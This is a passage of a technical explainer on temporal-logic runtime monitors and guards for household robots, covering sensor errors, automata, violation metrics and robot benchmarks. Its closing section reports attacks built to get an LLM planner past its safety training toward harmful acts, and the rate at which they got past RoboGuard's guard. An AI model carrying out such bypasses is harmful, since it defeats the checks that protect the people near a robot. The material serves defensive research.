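If the heater stands on a carpet, it is zero centimetres from something flammable, so the rule, read literally, would always forbid switching it on. Huang and colleagues handle a similar problem in their rule against collisions by listing the permitted contacts, such as a robot's hand on the handle of the drawer it has to open, and forbidding all others. HEATER needs a similar list of exceptions for floors. It also needs a default for objects that the vision model can't identify, and treating them as flammable is the cautious choice.

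### Predicates built from several measurements

No single sensor reports a "stable grasp", which Huang and colleagues require from the moment a robot picks something up until it lets go. Their program combines three tests, which it runs 20 times a second:

- Contact: at least two separate finger parts touch the object, and the fingers have closed past a set point.
- Identity: the same object has passed the contact test for five frames in a row.
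- Slip: since the previous frame, the object has moved less than 3 centimetres and turned less than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) relative to the gripper.

The slip test compares each frame with the one before it, so it can miss slow slipping. A bottle that slides 2 centimetres per frame passes every time, even though it is moving at 40 centimetres a second. A separate rule would detect the fall, because it accepts the end of a grasp only if the gripper was opening or something was already supporting the object.

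Peng and colleagues define "intact" as "not dropped and upright". An object counts as upright if it tilts by no more than 45, 30 or 15 degrees, depending on the task, with the strictest limit for containers of liquid. It counts as dropped if it ends up at floor level, and liquid counts as spilled if more than 15% of the simulated particles leave the container. These definitions use only physical quantities, so anyone with the recording can recompute the result. They also allow some outcomes a household would object to. A plate that slips and lands flat on the worktop still counts as intact, even if a real plate would have cracked, and a 300-millilitre mug of coffee can lose 45 millilitres without counting as a spill.

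### What a simulator supplies and a home doesn't

Huang and colleagues' monitor reads every contact, position, speed and joint angle in the simulated scene. They call this information privileged simulator state, and the robot's own control model receives none of it directly. For real robots, they suggest contact and force sensors for collisions and grasps, position tracking for containers and enclosures, and object recognition for properties such as "raw". The last column of the table applies these suggestions and adds other plausible options.

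| Proposition | Source in a simulator | Possible source in a home |
|---|---|---|
| heater_on | The heater's recorded state | Power reading from a smart plug |
| flammable_near | Object positions and hand-made tags | Depth camera, object recognition and a list of flammable things |
| Stable grasp | Finger contacts and exact positions | Force sensors in the fingers and a camera |
| Spilled | Count of liquid particles outside the container | Change in the weight the robot is holding |
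| Microwave empty | List of objects inside | Camera in the microwave, or a record of what went in and came out |
| Sanitized | None (always false) | Tap sensor and a camera that can see the hands |

The last row affects RAW MEAT. The kitchen simulator has no sanitizing action, so Huang and colleagues set the sanitizing proposition permanently to false. This turns "touch nothing clean until you have sanitized" into "never touch anything clean again". In a home, a monitor with the same grounding would raise an alarm even when cooks had washed their hands properly.

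Peng and colleagues' monitor requires simulator state, so when they moved to a physical robot arm, the person operating it judged safety instead. Across 12 matched conditions, the violation rates in simulation and on the real robot were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). This could reflect the change of judge as well as differences in physics. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately.

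### BLEACH and the contents of a bucket

Better cameras would not solve the problem with BLEACH, because diluted bleach looks like water. An image of someone pouring vinegar into a bucket doesn't show whether the mixture is dangerous. That depends on what someone poured in earlier, perhaps an hour before.

The monitor therefore has to keep a record for each container. The entry bleach_in becomes true when someone pours in a product that contains bleach, or liquid from another container whose bleach_in entry is true. It becomes false only when someone empties and rinses the container. A second entry, reactive_in, tracks ammonia and acids in the same way, and bleach_mixed is true when both entries are true for the same container.

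Huang and colleagues track contamination in much the same way. A mark passes from raw meat to a chopping board and from the board to a plate whenever two things touch for more than a second. Once the robot is marked, it stays marked for the rest of the run.

A record can be incomplete, and a third truth value, "unknown", can represent the missing values. In three-valued logic, "unknown and false" is false, because an "and" statement is false if any part of it is false. "Unknown and true" remains unknown.

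| Step | What happens | bleach_in | reactive_in | bleach_mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor starts, with a clear liquid already in the bucket | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 1 | Someone empties and rinses the bucket | false | false | false |
| 2 | Someone pours in bleach | true | false | false |
| 3 | Someone takes the bucket out of the camera's view for an hour | unknown | unknown | unknown |
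| 4 | Someone brings it back and pours in vinegar | unknown | true | **unknown** |

An engineer has to decide how the monitor treats "unknown" at step 4. If it treats "unknown" as false, it may miss the release of chlorine gas, but if it treats it as true, it will raise an alarm about every bucket with an uncertain history. The second choice is better for BLEACH because a resident can clear the alarm by rinsing the bucket before pouring. A robot can ask what the bucket contains before it adds anything.

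A monitor can often evaluate a formula even when the values of some symbols are unknown. When the heater is off, heater_on → ¬flammable_near is true even if the camera can't see the room, so the monitor needs data about the curtain only while the heater is on.

### From detector errors to false alarms

Suppose a detector checks for flammable objects near the heater ten times a second and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of frames. In an hour with the heater on and nothing near it, the expected number of false alarms is

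10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36

A household that runs the heater five hours a day would get about 5,400 false alarms a month and would probably switch the monitor off on the first evening.

The usual remedy is a persistence window, which delays the alarm until the detector has reported the object in several frames in a row. With a window of three frames and independent errors, the rate becomes

36,000 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.00004 an hour

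or about one false alarm in three years of continuous heating.

But errors in neighbouring frames are seldom independent. A detector that mistakes a metal fireguard for a blanket will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later, because the scene has hardly changed. Suppose that 0.1% of frames are still wrong, but each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The errors then come in runs that average ten frames, and there are 3.6 runs an hour. Of these, 81% last at least three frames, which produces about 2.9 false alarms an hour, some 80,000 times the rate for independent errors. If the detector always mistakes the fireguard for a blanket, no window, however long, will help, and someone has to correct the label.

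Windows also delay real alarms. A three-frame window adds 0.2 seconds if the detector recognizes the hazard in every frame. If it randomly misses the hazard in half the frames, three detections in a row take 14 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds. An event shorter than 0.2 seconds cannot fill the window. These delays matter little for a towel near a heater but a great deal when a toddler is reaching for a hot oven door.

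Errors do more damage in rules about order. In RAW MEAT, a single false "raw" frame bans salad until the next wash. At ten frames a second, with an independent 0.1% chance of error in each frame, the chance of at least one false "raw" frame within a minute is 45%. A false "wash" frame cancels a real ban, so the monitor raises no alarm when the cook reaches for the salad with contaminated hands. A cautious engineer would therefore require stronger evidence for "wash" than for "raw".

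The alarm threshold involves a similar trade-off. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and raises an alarm when it falls below a chosen threshold. In simulated driving, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lengthened the warning before one collision from 12.57 to 38.66 seconds, but it also raised the false-positive rate on safe drives from 0% to 100%. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate was 75%.

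### Choosing and testing the windows

Huang and colleagues use three main windows. Their monitor runs at 20 frames a second, so one frame lasts 50 milliseconds.

| Window | Length | Example of use | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 5 frames (0.25 s) | Deciding which object the robot is holding | In recordings of object stability, noise lasted 1–2 frames and real periods of stability at least 7 |
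| Grace | 20 frames (1 s) | Ignoring brief forbidden contacts | 90% of measured contacts were no longer than this |
| Timeout | 100 frames (5 s) | Waiting for a released object to settle | Of the objects that took longer, 22% never settled before the recording ended |

Only the persistence window has a clear basis in the data, because five frames falls in a gap between noise and real events. Contact durations have no such gap, so the grace period depends on how much contact the designer is willing to tolerate. A one-second grace period is reasonable for a robot that brushes against a cupboard but far too long for one that touches a person with a hot pan, so a household monitor would need different grace periods for different hazards.

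Huang and colleagues also used their recordings of human-steered robots to check that the monitor wasn't mostly reporting noise. In kitchen tasks, it flagged 6.6% of rule instances when robots acted on their own and 0.73% when humans steered them. In tabletop tasks, the figures were 0.8% and 0.10%. Human reviewers then examined all 81 violations it flagged in the human-steered recordings and 19 instances it had passed, and they agreed with the monitor in all 100 cases.

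This is good evidence that the monitor's alarms are justified, but weaker evidence that it catches every violation. Even if the 19 passed instances were a random sample, finding no errors among them would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 15%. The reviewers could also see the monitor's verdict while judging, which may have influenced them.

Huang and colleagues also varied seven thresholds one at a time. For six of them, none of the 6,680 verdicts changed anywhere in the range tested. For the seventh, the grace period for forbidden contact, agreement with the reviewers stayed at 100% up to 20 frames but fell to 75% at 40, presumably because the monitor stopped flagging some contacts that the reviewers had confirmed as violations. The sweep used only human recordings, so the other six thresholds might matter more for clumsier robots. All these tests used exact simulator state,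 so they show that the definitions work when the measurements are right, but sensors in a home would add errors.

### Putting bounds on what a camera sees

A monitor can allow for sensor errors by measuring how large they usually are. Conformal prediction does this with calibration data, past cases where the true answer is known. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies it to signal temporal logic. The paper's monitor estimates a formula's robustness from camera images and computes a lower bound on it that is correct with a chosen probability.

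Here is how the idea would work for HEATER:

1. Record 99 evenings with both the camera and an accurate distance sensor.
2. For each evening, note the largest amount by which the camera overestimated the distance.
3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 15 centimetres.
4. On a new evening, subtract 15 centimetres from every camera estimate.

The reduced estimates have at least a 90% probability of staying at or below the true distances throughout the new evening. If the camera measures 1.25 metres to the clothes horse, the lower bound is 1.10 metres and the monitor can confirm that HEATER holds. If it measures 1.10 metres, the bound is 0.95 metres and the monitor can't confirm that HEATER holds, although the clothes horse may still be far enough away.

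The 90% guarantee depends on the new evening being exchangeable with the 99 recorded ones, which roughly means it could equally well have been one of them. New curtains or a move to another house could break this assumption. Even when it holds, the bound may fail on one evening in ten. A stronger guarantee requires a wider margin and leaves more cases unconfirmed.

Hoxha and colleagues also show how to reuse one calibration for many rules. The robustness of a combined statement is the smallest or largest of its parts' robustness values, so if each part is off by at most 15 centimetres, the result is too. An engineer can therefore calibrate a fixed set of basic statements once and combine them with "and" and "or" without recalibrating.

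In tests on a simulated pedestrian crossing, the version of the monitor that estimates only the current values and builds up the history itself gave tighter bounds for rules about short periods. A second version, which directly estimates statements such as "this was true for the last K steps", gave bounds up to four times tighter over long periods. Both versions achieved the guaranteed coverage on real driving recordings from Waymo.

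*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor and Kapoor, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't use named measurements. The paper argues that the learned programs that turn images into propositions are often slow and brittle, and may not capture the intended meaning. Its monitor converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar images get similar lists. A rule can then require the robot to stay away from scenes that resemble a reference image, such as one of laundry draped over a heater. In robot-handling tests, the monitor's verdicts agreed closely with the true ones. For HEATER, however, a similarity score with no physical unit would replace the 1-metre limit, which a resident can check with a tape measure.

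A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could also supply propositions. Zhan and colleagues' tests offer indirect evidence that images help. Agents based on GPT-5 completed 67.8% of simulated runs without a violation with an image after every step, and 53.6% with text alone. But both versions also received a list of object positions, and the one with images chose its actions one at a time, so the difference doesn't measure how accurately the model recognizes hazards.

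A direct test would have to report false positives and missed hazards separately for each proposition, along with how long the errors last. Overall accuracy can be misleading. A model that correctly recognizes a safe room 95% of the time will still give 18 wrong answers an hour if the monitor queries it every ten seconds.

### What a correctness proof covers

The automaton that Huang and colleagues build from a formula accepts a trace exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. This guarantee applies to the trace the monitor receives. If the trace records that the cook washed their hands when they didn't, the automaton will evaluate the trace correctly, but its verdict may be wrong about what happened.

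To be useful in the real kitchen, the guarantee has to show that the verdict stays correct despite some errors in the trace. It would be simpler to bound the chance of any error, since a trace that is entirely correct with 95% probability gives a correct verdict with at least that probability. But if a detector makes independent errors in 0.1% of frames, the chance of an error-free hour at ten frames a second is practically zero.

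Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, develop a logic for studying which formulas are unaffected by which errors. They consider four errors that can alter a trace before it reaches the monitor: a step can repeat, disappear, swap places with its neighbour or have its contents changed. For example, messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order.

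The table applies these four changes to RAW MEAT. The cook follows the rule in the first trace and breaks it in the second.

| Change | Cook complies: {raw}, {wash}, {salad} | Cook violates: {raw}, {salad}, {wash} |
|---|---|---|
| A step repeats | correct verdict | correct verdict |
| A step disappears | false alarm if it is {wash} | missed violation if it is {raw} |
| The last two steps swap | false alarm | missed violation |
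| A step's contents become { } | false alarm if it was {wash} | missed violation if it was {raw} |

MICROWAVE is more robust because it checks each step separately. Swapping steps never changes the result, since a step with the microwave running and metal inside is a violation wherever it occurs. A lost step can hide a violation but can't create one, so an alarm is still trustworthy if the sensor connection drops some readings. Only an error in the contents of a step can cause a false alarm, for example when a detector mistakes the pattern on a plate for a fork.

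## Compiling a formula into a monitor and reading its verdicts

To check RAW MEAT, a monitor has to store only whether the cook has touched raw meat since last washing. A compiler can derive this requirement from the formula G(raw → (¬salad W wash)) alone, and it produces a finite automaton with only three states.

### Three states for RAW MEAT

The compiler splits the formula into what has to hold now and what has to hold from the next step on. Two equivalences are enough for RAW MEAT:

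- G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ X G φ.
- φ W ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ W ψ)).

R stands for the whole formula. At the start, the run has to satisfy R. If the first step is {raw}, the ban ¬salad W wash comes into force. Nobody washes or touches salad at that step, so the ban carries over, and the rest of the run has to satisfy both R and the ban. Another {raw} only adds a second copy of the same ban. A {wash} lifts the ban and leaves R, while a {salad} leaves the formula "false", which no continuation can satisfy. The remaining requirement is always R, R with the ban, or "false", and each of these becomes a state.

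| State | What the rest of the run has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Clean | R |
| Contaminated | R ∧ (¬salad W wash) |
| Violated | false |

The transition table gives the next state for every combination of propositions. The first column covers all four combinations that include wash, since washing always lifts the ban.

| Current state | wash is true | { } | {raw} | {salad} | {raw, salad} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
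| Clean | clean | clean | contaminated | clean | violated |
| Contaminated | clean | contaminated | contaminated | violated | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Here is the automaton on a six-step run, starting in the clean state.

| Step | What happens | True propositions | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cook rinses lettuce | {salad} | clean |
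| 1 | The cook cuts up a chicken | {raw} | contaminated |
| 2 | The cook throws away the packaging | { } | contaminated |
| 3 | The cook washes their hands | {wash} | clean |
| 4 | The cook moves the chicken to a pan | {raw} | contaminated |
| 5 | The cook tosses the salad | {salad} | **violated** |

The wash at step 3 doesn't excuse step 5, because the cook touched the chicken again in between.

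### Satisfied, violated or undecided

At step 4 the cook has broken no rule, but might still do so. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three verdicts to handle such cases. After any finite start of a run, the verdict is:

- violated, if no continuation satisfies the formula
- satisfied, if every continuation satisfies it
- undecided otherwise

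Their monitors report a violation or satisfaction at the first step where it is certain. The formula determines which verdicts are possible.

| Formula | Can become "violated" | Can become "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| G(raw → (¬salad W wash)) | yes | no |
| ¬door_open W mitts_on | yes | yes, when someone puts on mitts before opening the door |
| F oven_off | no | yes, when the oven is off |
| G(oven_on → F oven_off) | no | no |

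Most household rules start with G ("always"), so the best verdict a monitor can give on them while it is running is "undecided". If a cook has washed after handling chicken every time for ten years, the verdict on RAW MEAT is still "undecided", because the cook could fail to wash the next time.

The last formula in the table stays undecided forever because its "eventually" has no deadline. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls the start of a run "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a definite verdict. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) makes such formulas more useful by splitting "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. An oven that is on presumably violates the formula until someone switches it off. This verdict would work for a status light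 on the kitchen wall but not for an alarm, which would sound every time someone used the oven.

When a run ends, LTLf settles the undecided cases. The engineer's compiler marks each state of the automaton as accepting or not, and the run satisfies the formula if it ends in an accepting state. For RAW MEAT, the clean and contaminated states are both accepting.

Replacing the weak until (W) in the formula with a strong until (U) leaves the transition table unchanged and only makes the contaminated state non-accepting. A monitor therefore gives identical verdicts for the two formulas until the last step. An engineer testing a live monitor in a kitchen would never notice that a translator had written U for W. The mistake would show up only when someone scored finished recordings.

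*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against using finite-trace logics for monitoring at all, because a monitor has seen only the beginning of a longer run. This is a good reason to keep the three verdicts in a home monitor that runs for months. A robot's task does end, but the recording may stop at any moment.

Huang and colleagues allow for this in the detailed formulas that their software runs. The grasping formula replaces the template's strong until with weak until. The formulas that use "eventually" have a time limit, partly because there is no time to observe whether the robot recovers from a violation that appears only in the last frame.

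### The cost of a monitor

In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the formulas people write rarely produce monitors that large. Bauer and colleagues compiled the LTL formulas behind the 1999 catalogue of specification patterns, and almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

Deadlines are the main exception among the household rules. With one-minute steps, OVEN needs 12 states: one for when no deadline is running, ten for the minutes left, and one for a violation. With one-second steps, it needs 602. Keeping the countdown outside the automaton, as AutoTap does, avoids these extra states.

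Compiling each rule separately can reduce the number of states. Ten monitors with three states each have 30 states in total, whereas one automaton for all ten rules could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Separate monitors also show which rule the robot broke. Peng and colleagues compile one automaton for each part of a task's safety rule before the robot starts moving.

At each step, a monitor only looks up the next state in a table, which takes the same time after a year as after a minute. The table can be large, because n propositions have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. RAW MEAT has three propositions and 8 combinations, but a rule with 20 propositions would have over a million. Programs such as Spot avoid listing every combination by labelling each transition with a condition, such as "wash" or "salad and not wash".

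The number of copies often matters more than the size of each one. A rule about objects needs a monitor for every matching object or combination of objects, as in this made-up home:

| Rule | One copy for each | In the home | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW MEAT | Cook | 3 cooks | 3 |
| LID | Container | 30 containers | 30 |
| KNIFE | Pair of knife and child | 12 knives, 2 children | 24 |
| HEATER | Pair of heater and flammable object | 2 heaters, 40 objects | 80 |

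At 20 steps a second, these 137 monitors make 2,740 lookups a second, which a cheap processor can easily handle. Providing the propositions' values is harder, since HEATER alone needs 80 distances at every step.

HEATER needs only one copy if the grounding program combines the pairs into a single proposition, "something flammable is near a heater that is on". This works because HEATER's verdict on each step depends only on that step. RAW MEAT's verdict also depends on earlier steps, so its copies have to stay separate. If Anna and Ben shared one monitor, Anna could touch the chicken, Ben could wash his hands, and the monitor would return to clean and miss the violation when Anna touched the salad.

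### After the first violation

Every entry in the bottom row of the transition table is "violated". This is unavoidable for a monitor that reports whether the whole run can still satisfy the formula, because if every continuation of a run breaks the rule, so does every continuation of a longer version of that run. *Runtime Verification* proves that all definite verdicts are permanent, including "satisfied".

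This is a serious limitation in a home. If a monitor detects a violation of RAW MEAT on Monday, it will stay in the violated state on Tuesday, whether or not the cook washes. It can't report how often the cook breaks the rule or how long the danger lasts.

Huang and colleagues get around this by pairing each formula with a recovery formula that describes when the situation is back to normal. When the automaton reaches its violated state, their program records the violation and starts tracking the recovery formula. Once the recovery formula holds, the program returns the automaton to its starting state so that it can detect another violation.

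For RAW MEAT, washing is the natural recovery condition. The number of violations depends on this choice, as the run {raw}, {salad}, {salad}, {wash}, {raw}, {salad} shows:

| What the program does after a violation | Violations counted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Returns to clean at the next wash | 2 |
| Returns to contaminated immediately | 3 |

The second policy counts episodes of contamination, and the third counts every forbidden touch. Both counts can be useful, but they aren't comparable. Returning to clean immediately would be a mistake, because the monitor would then treat unwashed hands as washed. Huang and colleagues avoid this in their contamination rule by storing the robot's contamination in a proposition that stays true when the automaton resets.

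Re-arming made a large difference for some kinds of rule in their kitchen tests. In most categories, a run that broke a rule broke it once. For collisions and other bad contact, runs with a violation averaged 3.1 to 4.5 violations, depending on the robot's control model. A monitor that stopped at the first violation would have missed more than two-thirds of them.

Peng and colleagues don't re-arm their monitors, since they only ask whether each run was safe. They also don't blame the robot for a violation that occurs before it has touched anything, because that reflects how the scene was set up. Because the violated state is permanent, this exemption can hide later violations. If a cup fell over by itself at the start, the run would count as safe even if the robot then knocked over every other cup. This didn't affect their results, because no run in their experiments had a violation before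 the first touch.

### Rules that never came into play

We may learn little about the robot from a run without a violation, because the robot may have satisfied the rules only vacuously. For example, a robot that spends the evening parked in a corner vacuously satisfies RAW MEAT, LID and OVEN.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to divide the number of violations by the number of times the rule came into play. A triggering event occurs when the "if" part of a rule becomes true and the robot then either fulfils or violates the rule. For a rule φ with N triggering events and V violations, the rate is V/N. Suppose two robots each do 100 runs:

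| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Times it touched raw meat | 10 | 80 |
| Violations of RAW MEAT | 4 | 16 |
| Violations per run | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Violations per triggering event | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When Robot A touches meat, it is twice as likely as the other robot to break the rule. It looks four times safer per run only because it seldom touches meat.

The measure has weak points. A plain ban such as G ¬collision has no "if" part, so someone must decide what counts as an opportunity to break it. Huang and colleagues count unintended contact as the opportunity, which gives a robot no credit for steering around an obstacle. A clumsy robot that drops and regrasps things creates extra triggering events, which lower its rate if most of the extra grasps are harmless. The rate can exceed 1 because a single event can lead to several violations. It was between 1.15 and 1.96 for the contamination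 rule in the simulated kitchens, where the robot has no way to wash.

Huang and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of a task's rules that a run triggers, compared with human demonstrations of the same task. Failed runs triggered rules more often than successful runs of similar complexity, but they triggered fewer different rules. The robots fumbled with the first few objects and never reached the later stages of the task.

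Peng and colleagues offer a simpler remedy, which is to compute the violation rate only among runs in which the robot touched a task object. This avoids having to decide what triggers each rule, but it removes only the most obvious cases. A robot that nudges a container and then stops still counts as having taken part, even though LID never applied.

### Does a more capable robot break fewer rules?

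Huang and colleagues tested seven control models on LIBERO's 40 tabletop tasks and five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, a more complex simulator. Each model attempted each task 50 times. On LIBERO, models that completed more tasks had fewer violations per triggering event (r = −0.99). On RoboCasa365, the correlation was positive (r = +0.66) but not statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can be the least safe on complex tasks, but five models are too few to establish that. If success and safety were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still appear more than one time in five. The result does show that we can't assume the pattern on LIBERO holds in a kitchen.

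A second comparison gives better evidence because it keeps the model design fixed. Huang and colleagues tested three versions of GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia robot model, that differed only in training. The success rate rose from 17.8% for the weakest version to 54.7% for the strongest, while violations per triggering event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The strongest version still broke at least one rule in 35.5% of runs.

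Although the average stayed flat, violations of the grasping rules fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per triggering event, and violations of the rules about getting food and liquid into the right container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. These changes barely affected the average because two other categories, bad contact and starting an action under unsafe conditions, accounted for 88% of the events. An average that counts all violations equally is a poor guide to which robot to buy, because spilling boiling water matters more to a household than brushing against a cupboard.

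Task length had a clearer effect. On RoboCasa365, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% on single-action tasks to 60% on the longest ones. Long tasks offer more opportunities to break a rule, which explains part of the increase, but the violation rate per triggering event also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075.

Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggering event as successful ones, but every model broke rules in some of its successful runs. In plating and serving tasks, however, successful runs had more violations per event than average, about 0.10 compared with 0.06 for all runs. A robot may finish such a task because it broke a rule, for example by shoving a glass aside to make room for a plate.

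### Robots that look safe because they do little

Peng and colleagues found the same gap between success and safety in more than 23,000 runs of their own benchmark. After training on safe demonstrations, the models still broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of the runs that completed the task. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of all runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

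Before that training, three models looked about 80% safe, largely because they did little. The overall violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot touched a task object, multiplied by the violation rate among those runs. The table shows both factors before and after training. Some entries in the first two columns are calculated from other rates that Peng and colleagues report.

| Model | Runs in which it touched a task object | Violations among those runs | Violations among all runs |
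|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 22.3% → 17.5% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 16.7% → 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 16.8% → 37.3% |

Training made all three models safer in the runs where they touched something. By the measure in the last column, though, it made π0 and SmolVLA more dangerous. A home with the trained SmolVLA would see more than twice as many runs with a violation as a home with the untrained one. The middle column is the better measure of how carefully a robot works, and the last column is the better measure of how much harm to expect from owning it.

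Peng and colleagues measure safety and usefulness together by reporting the share of runs that complete the task without a violation. This share rose from almost nothing to between 7.5% and 29.8%, averaged over very different tasks. No model broke a rule when picking an item out of cluttered tableware, perhaps partly because many of these tasks have a lenient limit on tilting, but the share of them completed safely ranged from 0% to 81.2%. In two other groups of tasks, putting things in a drawer and cleaning a container before pouring in food, every trained model completed fewer than 2% of runs safely.

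Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations per drawer task, but the share of safe completions stayed near zero. They suggest that training may need to include near-failures and recoveries, which flawless demonstrations leave out.

### Safe plans and unsafe runs

The models in these two benchmarks control a robot's movements directly. Zhan and colleagues tested language models that write a plan first, and checked both the plans and the simulated runs against the rules. The table gives the results for models that received text but no images.

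| Model | Safe plans | Safe plans that reach the goal | Safe runs | Safe runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 88.8% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 76.3% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 67.7% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to how plans are turned into movement. A model may choose coordinates that put a kettle too close to a laptop, and the software that carries out the action usually can't stop partway through for safety.

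But the size of the drop doesn't measure the effect of execution, because the two levels use different tasks and simulators. The plans were for VirtualHome, which carries out symbolic actions without detailed physics. The runs used the AI2-THOR scenes with planted hazards, and their rules included physical details such as distances. GPT-5 had the least safe plans and the safest runs, which may reflect these differences as much as any skill at turning plans into movements. A fairer test would execute the same plans in the same simulator and count how many of the safe ones led to a violation.

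Inaction may also distort the safety figures for runs. Among the models that received images, Gemma-3-27B had the highest share of safe runs, at 77.3%, and the lowest share that reached the goal, at 30.5%. In 15.6% of its runs, it reached the goal safely. Without a count of how often each rule came into play, there is no way to tell how many of the safe runs involved handling a hazard carefully and how many never got near one.

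## Blocking an action and asking for a new plan

The monitors in these tests recorded violations without stopping the robots. To prevent a violation, an engineer can put the monitor between the agent, which chooses actions, and the software that carries them out. The monitor then acts as a guard, which checks each proposed action and can block it or ask for a new plan.

### Checking one step ahead

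A guard simulates the next step before the robot moves. It needs the monitor's current state q, a description s of the scene and a model f of what each action does. Here f(s, a) is the predicted scene after action a, L(f(s, a)) is the set of atomic propositions true in that scene, and δ is the monitor's transition table. The guard allows the action exactly when

δ(q, L(f(s, a))) ≠ violated

Suppose a robot has just cut up a chicken, so its monitor for RAW MEAT is in the contaminated state.

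| Proposed action | Predicted propositions | Next state | Guard's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the lettuce | {salad} | violated | Blocks it, because the robot has touched raw meat and not washed |
| Wash the gripper | {wash} | clean | Allows it |
| Pick up the lettuce | {salad} | clean | Allows it |

The guard tries each action on a copy of the monitor. Since the robot didn't touch the lettuce on the first attempt, the real monitor stays in the contaminated state and doesn't enter the violated state, which it could never leave.

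When a guard blocks an action, it should also return the reason to the language model. Otherwise the model's prompt is unchanged, and it will probably propose the same action or a similar one. LogicGuard also makes its actor choose again, and it enforces rules that a second model proposed.

The check can fail if the prediction is wrong. If a napkin hides a fork in the microwave, the guard predicts {running} instead of {running, metal_inside} and allows the microwave to start. A single predicted scene also leaves out what happens during a long action. A robot can begin and end "carry the pan to the table" in safe positions and still pass close to a child on the way.

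### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard of this kind for robots that take their plans from a language model. An expert writes the rules in English, a language model translates each one into LTL, and the expert checks the formulas. A program then joins them with "and" and compiles them into one automaton.

While the robot works, the automaton alone decides which actions to block. After it blocks one, a language model writes an explanation from the rules and the propositions that changed, and the agent's next prompt includes this explanation. A poor explanation can delay the agent, but it can't let a forbidden action through.

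The Safety Chip also treats stopping as an action. In one example, a robot has to deliver a book under ten rules. When it tries to stop, the guard blocks the action because the robot still has to visit the television and put some mail on a table. A guard can therefore enforce rules that use "eventually". Under G(oven_on → F oven_off), for example, it can block the robot from finishing its task while the oven is on. The robot could still leave the oven on for hours before trying to finish.

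Yang and colleagues tested the guard on 20 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules concerned the order of visiting rooms, and the other objects and appliances. They used GPT-4 for all the language processing.

| Version | Safe, room rules | Task completed, room rules | Safe, object rules | Task completed, object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
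| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Guard, translations unchecked | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Guard, translations checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The guard barely reduced the number of completed tasks when its formulas were correct. Without the experts' check, mistranslated rules allowed some violations and also interfered with the tasks. The 100% safety rate shows that the enforcement worked as designed, but it doesn't predict safety in a home, because the simulator supplied the true state of every object.

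The researchers then tried the guard on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They gave it two tasks, each with up to ten rules. With expert-checked formulas, every run was safe and 98% completed the task. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The guarded robot stopped without breaking a rule, while the agents without a guard continued and broke the rules.

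### General rules adapted to the scene

The Safety Chip needs an expert to write rules for each home. RoboGuard, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, starts from three general rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. It adapts them to the robot's map, a graph of places and the objects in each. A language model takes the rules, the robot's list of commands and the map as input, works through each rule step by step, and generates LTL formulas for that scene. In a home with a wet hallway floor, the third rule might become G ¬goto(hallway).

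The model that writes the rules never receives the user's request, so a request that manipulates the planner into a dangerous act does not influence that model.

In the second stage, a program turns the proposed plan into a sequence of propositions such as goto(kitchen) and runs it through the automaton for the formulas. If the sequence ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, the program falls back on behavior that satisfies the safety formulas. The printed algorithm has only these two outcomes, although the paper describes this stage as following the user's plan as closely as safety permits. One forbidden step could therefore keep the robot from carrying out nine harmless steps in the same plan.

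The test used 70 requests for harmful behavior, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of simulated environments. When users asked plainly, the GPT-4o planner's own training stopped all but 1.3% of the requests. Attacks designed to get around that training succeeded far more often, and RoboGuard achieved the large reduction described in the first section against the most effective of these. Attackers who could see the guard's formulas and the map succeeded 5.2% of the time.

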